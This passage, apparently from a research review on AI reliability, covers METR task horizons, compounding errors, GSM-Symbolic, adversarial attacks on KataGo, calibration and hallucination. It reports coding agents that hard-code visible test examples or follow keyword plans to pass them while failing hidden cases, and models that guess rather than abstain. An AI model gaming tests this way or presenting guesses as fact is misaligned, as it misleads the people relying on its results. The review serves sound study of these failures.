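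The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR stresses how uncertain the correction is. The choice of tasks matters even more. Measured on only the private tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 50% horizon.

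### The newest horizons

Despite this uncertainty, horizons have clearly grown fast. In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, the strongest models were near the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

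On November 20, 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold per year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

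Progress was weaker on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics but is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. If this explains the gap, time horizons measured on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to performance on work where it takes months to learn whether a decision was good. These two kinds of task are too few to show how general the weakness is.

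Results from inside AI companies also suggest caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's own work with estimates of METR's measure derived from a general index of AI capability. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap may come from the conversion, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so dividing METR's horizons by 33 would not be a reliable correction. Still, the gap is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

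In an October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time do not mean equal increases in difficulty. They estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for the flat stretch predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, but they warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among longer tasks.

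The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

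For reliability, a more telling figure is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. If models were becoming more reliable relative to what they can sometimes do, the ratio should shrink. Three pairs of published horizons go the other way:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
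| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* gives the first pair, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the second. Both predate the larger suite used for Opus 4.6, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on that suite, their 50% horizons generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

The increase in the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is probably exaggerated. The fit for Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks, which raise the estimated 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. METR's correction for noisy human times alone reduces the model's ratio from 10 to about 6. METR also tried giving every model the same slope b, which forces the ratio to be the same for all of them. This version predicted held-out results best, so the data provide little reason to think that the ratio has really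 changed. There is also no sign that it has fallen. If it is constant, models can still do much longer tasks at 80% success than before, but the 80% horizon grows only as fast as the 50% horizon.

### Experiments on carrying out a plan

METR's tasks combine knowledge, planning and execution, so a failure could come from any of them. Puzzles with a known solution method make it easier to study execution alone. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

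A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the test was flawed. A Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and writing them all out would exceed the models' output limits. Models could do much better when asked for a short program that generates the moves. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were also impossible, yet the test scored models as failing them.

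Output limits do not explain every failure, because models also failed on puzzles whose full solutions would fit within those limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a few moves at a time and still found failures on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. However, models could solve very large river-crossing puzzles when a solution existed.

In the Tower of Hanoi, even a constant error rate would look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles, 36% of ten-disc puzzles and 2% of twelve-disc puzzles. The errors may not be random, though. In a small pilot, Zhao found that failures concentrated on one systematic mistake. Either way, failing to write out thousands of moves perfectly is weak evidence that a model does not understand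 the puzzle. A system that votes on each move has since made more than a million moves without an error.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that matched words with numbers. On each turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on a single turn still became less accurate as the turns went on.

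To test whether long inputs alone caused this, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to include different numbers of wrong answers. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors, and this happened in larger models too. One plausible reason is that prediction training rewards a model for continuing text in the way it began, and text that starts with many mistakes often has more later on. This breaks the assumption in (1 − e)ⁿ that errors are independent, because e rises after a mistake.

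Earlier errors do not always raise the later error rate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* summarises results in which they did so in models that answered without written reasoning, but Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed relatively stable with reasoning switched on. A model that works out each step afresh may depend less on its earlier answers.

Results are more uneven on more realistic tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. They divided every task into three to six weighted parts and gave partial credit for each part an agent completed correctly.

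In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. How much scores drop on tasks that take people longer therefore depends on the kind of work. A person needs much longer to read five documents than one, but the extra reading may be easy for an agent, while a large change to a program can involve many parts that have to work together.

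The ranking of models also changed with task length, so a test on medium tasks did not reliably identify the best model for very long ones. Results varied more across long tasks than across short ones, especially for the strongest models, whose variance at least doubled. Khanal and colleagues treat this as a sign of capability rather than instability. Much of the increase may occur because pass-or-fail scores vary most when the success rate is near 50%. A strong model that passes 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones will show a large increase in variance, while a weak model that fails nearly all long tasks will show little variance on them.

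The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues use this term for a change from coherent work to behavior such as looping, self-contradiction or inventing tool results. They think strong models are more prone to meltdowns because these models attempt more ambitious strategies. The 19% figure is rough because the detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools an agent uses within a few steps. It would miss an agent that keeps repeating a single command, and it might count one that has good reasons to use several tools.

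Khanal and colleagues tested whether giving an agent a memory of what it has already done helps on long tasks. Compared with a basic scaffold, adding the memory lowered scores or made no difference for each of the ten models. They tested only a simple form of memory, and better designs may help. But a fuller record also keeps the agent's mistakes in its context, which made further mistakes more likely in experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

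## How performance changes with wording and unfamiliar conditions

In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, scores on medium-length tasks did not reliably show which model would do best on very long ones. Length is only one of many ways in which real work can differ from a test. A model's score is an average over the kinds of case in the test set:

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind is. Suppose a model gets 99% of ordinary cases right but always fails on a rare kind that makes up 0.1% of the test. It scores 98.9% on the test. If conditions change and the rare kind becomes 20% of cases, accuracy falls to 79%. An opponent who finds the rare kind and presents nothing else reduces accuracy to zero.

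### Shortcuts and how to test for them

Prediction training makes such weak spots likely because using any cue that helps predict the data lowers the loss, even if the cue has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Researchers call reliance on such cues shortcut learning. Suppose that in a collection of school mathematics problems, the word "discount" goes with multiplication 98% of the time. If a network multiplies whenever the word appears, learning what a discount is would barely lower its loss further. A test set from the same collection would not expose the problem, because the cue works just as often there. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that language models often treated "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. The taxi network that failed after a few detours had a similar weakness.

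Researchers measure sensitivity to wording by rewriting a question without changing its meaning and comparing the scores. They measure sensitivity to surroundings by keeping the task the same but renaming database fields, making a tool return an error or adding irrelevant details. Rabanser and colleagues included paraphrases and tool faults in their tests of 15 models. Testing against an opponent takes more work because someone has to search for inputs that make the model fail, often by training a second model to find them. This search looks for the worst case, while paraphrases and tool faults measure average performance over changes that the testers thought of.

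### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because it is public, its questions may have appeared in models' training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues, a team at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

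Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the original 100 questions. Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of questions, and Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points.

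Accuracy fell most when questions included an added clause that didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

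### Objections to the mathematics results

The variation across the 50 sets is about what chance would produce. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* treats each answer as an independent trial with the same probability of success. On that assumption, a model that gets 74 of 100 questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 65% and 82%. Llama3-8B-instruct scored 74% on the original questions and from about 69% to 81% on the sets.

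Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model that understands a question should solve it whatever names it contains, so such variation is a problem even if chance alone would produce it. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Both sides have a point. Independent trials describe the erratic agent B of the first section, whereas the consistent agent A would get the same score on every set. Variation that would be expected from agent B is still unreliability, though some of it comes from arithmetic slips rather than from misreading the question.

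The new versions may also have been harder. One published template draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500, while the original question had 62. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all of that template's arithmetic correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers close to the original. If other templates have the same problem, it could explain much of Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points.

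Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new questions tend to be larger. They retested 20 of the 25 models, using a statistical method that allows for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight. In four of these, the change was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. A real drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original questions, so the other 12 models may not be fully robust either.

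The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that the drop came from arithmetic errors. Gemma-2b did better when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities first. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. They tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and none of the more recent ones.

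*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 repeat of the test of irrelevant clauses, using the older GPT-4o and two newer Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. The large drops in accuracy seen in 2024 returned on these questions. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as a note that a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point shots to two-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 clauses as truly irrelevant. Adding those clauses lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, which could be due to chance.

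The lack of a clear drop on the filtered questions suggests that ambiguous questions, rather than weak reasoning, caused much of the original effect. Progress since 2024 cannot be the main explanation, because the old GPT-4o also did well on the filtered questions. However, a language model did the filtering, and it may have rejected the clauses that confuse language models. A looser audit by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses and also found no clear drop.

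Some of the failures in 2024 were real mistakes. One question asked how much Liam should pay "now" for school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% cheaper last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off the current price and answered $261.90 instead of the correct $291, which is hard to defend as a reading of the question.

### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to try to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it in 2022. It combines a search through possible continuations with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. *Beyond the Board* (2024), by the research group FAR.AI, explains that the network learns from games the program plays against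 itself. KataGo's strength also depends on how many moves it evaluates during the search, which are called "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

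A second attacker, trained against the patched program, exploits a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that estimate can stay high many moves after the game is irreversibly lost.

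This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet it loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from records of its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

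Two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, shared KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Tony Wang, who co-wrote the study, calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would normally rank among the 250 best.

KataGo probably has this weakness because it learned by playing against itself. If its network misjudges rings, its opponent's does too, so neither side learns to exploit the mistake. KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Such a shortcut could work in nearly all ordinary games. More self-play makes the program stronger in those games but provides few examples that would correct the rule.

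### How well the defences held

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the training games from positions containing rings, and it stopped the original attacker. For the second, the researchers trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of network that language models use, in case KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

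| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring and gift positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
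| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table are variations on the original ring. People find the differences between these variations subtle and defend against them equally easily, but the trained defenders did not generalise well between them. The transformer program's failure suggests that the type of network was not the cause, which makes training by self-play a more likely one.

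The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers, though the last attacker still won 42% of games against it. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, so later versions may be more robust.

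Robustness should in some ways be easier to achieve in Go, because the rules are fixed, each move must be legal, and the program is far better than any human. But a program that learns only from its own games trains on less varied data than a language model that learns from the text of millions of writers. The results show that a highly skilled program can have a weakness that a beginner could avoid, but not how common such weaknesses are in language models.

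### Agents that pass only the visible examples

Shortcuts can also arise when a model builds something for someone else. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written requirements for new agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent had to build the whole agent from scratch. It could test its work on two visible examples before the researchers ran the finished agent on six hidden ones. A language model graded the results from 0 to 100.

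Five models each attempted these ten tasks. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the new agent scored at least 90 on the visible examples by the end of development, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One coding agent had written the two visible examples into its program.

The fall from 90 to 9.9 reflects more than how well the agents handle new inputs. The hidden cases were designed to cover written requirements that the visible cases left out, so an agent could fail because it lacked a feature. Across all traced attempts, 58% of runs on hidden cases failed basic checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. A customer would still have received an agent that did not do the job, despite its nearly perfect results on the examples.

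Five other tasks give a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agents had to improve an existing agent's score on a benchmark. They raised it by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords in each case and followed a prepared plan for that type of case. This raised the visible score by 59.4 points and lowered the hidden score by 15.1.

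In a smaller experiment on two tasks, showing models two examples instead of none raised the average hidden score by about 30 points, but showing four was no better than showing two. The main comparison included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether scale and longer reasoning help

The 2024 mathematics results suggest that larger models, and models trained to reason at length before answering, cope better with changed questions. This table compares accuracy on the reworded questions with accuracy after Mirzadeh and colleagues added either two clauses that made the problem harder or one that was meant to be irrelevant:

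| Model | Reworded | Two harder clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2b-it | 40.1% | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The three Gemma models belong to one family, so size probably explains much of the difference between them. GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in more than the length of their reasoning, but o1-preview was the only one of the five models whose score did not fall when the problems became harder. The last column is less reliable because some of the clauses may have been ambiguous. The planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues show a similar pattern, with the newest models losing a much smaller share of their solutions than older ones when names were random.

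In Go, search is the closest equivalent to longer reasoning, and its benefit depends on what the network has learned. Increasing the original KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the attacker's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. For the December 2023 version, which had trained on ring positions, 16 times as many visits lowered a new attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*. Search probably helps more when the network's estimates are at least partly right, because the program uses them to choose which moves to examine.

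Greater playing strength did not protect KataGo in the same way. The ring attacker won every game against the newest network playing without search, but it did much worse against a far earlier, weaker version. Wang, Gleave and colleagues infer that each stage of training has its own weaknesses.

Extra training on one kind of change may not help a model handle another kind. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, it did slightly better on new questions of that kind but worse on questions with two added clauses. Variety in training therefore seems to matter as well as the amount, but finding varied failures takes a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

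## Whether a model knows when it will fail

Testers will not find every weakness in advance, so it matters whether a model's confidence falls when the model is about to fail. KataGo's network often predicted an almost certain win until just before the ring attack succeeded.

Errors are much easier to manage when the model flags them. Suppose two models each process 1,000 insurance claims. The first gets 100 wrong, all among the 150 it marks as doubtful. The second gets 20 wrong but marks none as doubtful. If staff check the first model's 150 doubtful claims, they catch every error. If they check 150 of the second model's claims at random, they catch three errors on average and miss 17. They would have to check all 1,000 to be sure of catching every error. The first model is therefore safer to use, even though it makes five times as many errors.

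Users can also learn from a model's pattern of errors when it is likely to fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, note that early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, which encouraged people to use them as calculators, but they could still fail at "Add 3913 and 92".

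### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Researchers measure how well a model predicts its own errors by asking it for the probability that each of its answers is right and comparing these probabilities with the results.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. To calculate the calibration error, testers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

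Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

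Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, succeeds at seven and states a confidence of 70% every time. Its calibration is perfect, because 70% of its answers are right. But all 21 pairings of a success with a failure are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Each success adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the Brier total and each failure adds 0.7² = 0.49, which gives an average of 0.21. The table compares this with two other ways of stating confidence on the same ten tasks:

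| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 99% on every task | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 80% on the seven successes, 40% on the three failures | 0.26 | 1 | 0.08 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check. The third is almost as badly calibrated as the second, yet anyone who checks every answer with confidence below 60% will find all three failures. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. With enough past results, an engineer could learn that the third model's 80% means near-certain success and its 40% means near-certain failure. This wouldn't help with the first model, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination separately in their 15 models.

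### Why prediction training produces false answers

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such answers to two causes, one in each stage of training.

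The cause in the prediction stage is statistical, and it would operate even if the training text contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid statements with the seemingly easier job of classifying statements as valid or not. In their classification problem, half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, while the other half are random errors. Any language model can do this job. It accepts a statement if its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. They proved that

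generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements it would accept and how often such statements occur in the source of the training text.

The proof adds up two kinds of mistake. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates them more than 10% of the time. Suppose it also rejects 30% of the valid text. If δ is zero, the model generates rejected statements 30% of the time too. Nearly all of that 30% is false, because each rejected statement has a tiny probability and few of them are valid. The model therefore generates errors about 40% of the time, which is twice the classifier's error rate of 20%. The correction |V|/|E| is small when errors far outnumber valid responses.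 A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is about half a percentage point.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a network can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from prediction training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The prediction uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in the training text.

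Prediction training also keeps δ small. If raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together would reduce the loss, further training should do so. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid errors but predict text very poorly.

Kalai and colleagues think some systems can avoid hallucination. A database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. Some errors also happen because the model is bad at the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word in its reasoning, correctly counted one.

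### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstention. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions with certainty and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the remaining 40 correctly. The first abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, scores 70 and gives 30 wrong answers, so it ranks higher despite its errors.

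Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer would earn one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only if the chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t.

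The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores an average of 0.2 points at the 75% threshold and −1 point at the 90% threshold. In ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the threshold t is 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. In the 100-question example, the abstaining model would still score 60 points at a 75% threshold, while the guessing model would drop to −20.

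The same arithmetic applies outside tests. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

A model can follow this rule well only if its confidence discriminates between tasks it will get right and tasks it will get wrong. With a threshold of 75%, the model that always states 70% would abstain on all ten tasks in the table and score 0, while the model that always states 99% would answer them all and score −2. The third model would answer only the seven tasks it gets right and score 7. The third model's calibration still matters, because it would abstain on all ten tasks if the threshold were 90%.

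Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring. They expect new hallucination tests alone to have little effect, since a model that abstains when unsure would still lose points on nearly all other benchmarks. They also want testers to state the threshold, so that one model can be best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be.

### How well the explanation holds up

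*Why Language Models Hallucinate* is "entirely theoretical", as its co-author Vempala said in a talk of the same title. Its result about prediction training is a proof, which holds if its assumptions do. Its claim about grading is an argument from incentives, and leaves open how much of the hallucination in finished models comes from grading. GPT-4's record fits the argument, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after prediction training and less so after reinforcement learning. But training on human ratings could have caused this change even if benchmarks played no part. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes such training as a further source of hallucination that complements the causes Kalai and colleagues identify, and notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. If such training is an important cause, improving how benchmarks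 are scored will fix only part of the problem.

The same paper sets out a more pessimistic view, based on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some possible input. The proof seems compatible with the example of the database and calculator, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as hallucination, while the database avoids false statements by declining most questions.

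A search engine gives a model facts that its weights lack, but when the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

Few studies have tested the penalty idea directly. *Why Telling an LLM to Be Careful Doesn't Work* (Grandon, 2026), a developer's account of experiments on Google's open Gemma models, reports that prompts describing a penalty produced no abstentions. This is weak evidence against the proposal, which aims to change what developers train models to do, but it suggests that announcing a penalty has little effect on models that have not been trained to respond to one.

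Models give some usable signs of uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Disagreement between repeated answers is another sign. It would have exposed all three of the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up, but it can't expose an error that a model repeats in every run.

### Fewer abstentions and the same easy mistakes

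The best-known evidence that capable models had become worse at abstaining comes from older models, released between 2020 and 2023. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each question came in 15 wordings, and software sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The researchers rated difficulty from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail.

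Larger models, and models with more post-training, gave more correct answers. But post-trained models also gave more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions; GPT-4 avoided almost none. As questions got harder, models made more mistakes but did not reliably avoid more questions.

The models also remained unreliable on easy questions. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo came mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty level. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Users therefore could not assume that a model able to do hard tasks would get easy ones right.

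People did not make up for this by checking. In a second study, participants judged whether model outputs were correct and often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. The only tasks where they missed few errors were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are easy to check.

The early models often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer. The researchers counted this as avoidance, so some of the avoidance that disappeared in later models was not caution. When later models did avoid a question, they were more likely to say that they lacked the knowledge, which is an improvement. Still, users are more likely to notice a meaningless response than a plausible wrong one.

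"Less reliable" in the study's title also refers to whether people can anticipate a model's errors. The post-trained models were generally more consistent than the earlier ones across different wordings of a question, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

Science Media Centre Spain collected reactions from outside experts in *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya objected that the study's models dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better on the study's examples in informal tests. Andreas Kaltenbrunner noted that anagrams and additions are particularly hard for language models and that few people use them for these tasks. Josep Curto pointed out that the human participants were not experts, a limitation noted in the study.

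Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of newer models still failing in the same ways. The o1-preview model unscrambled "electroluminescence" from its jumbled letters but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The o1 models sometimes spent more than 100 seconds on a very hard question and then answered it wrongly instead of declining. The researchers picked these examples to make a point, so the examples don't show how often such failures occurred.

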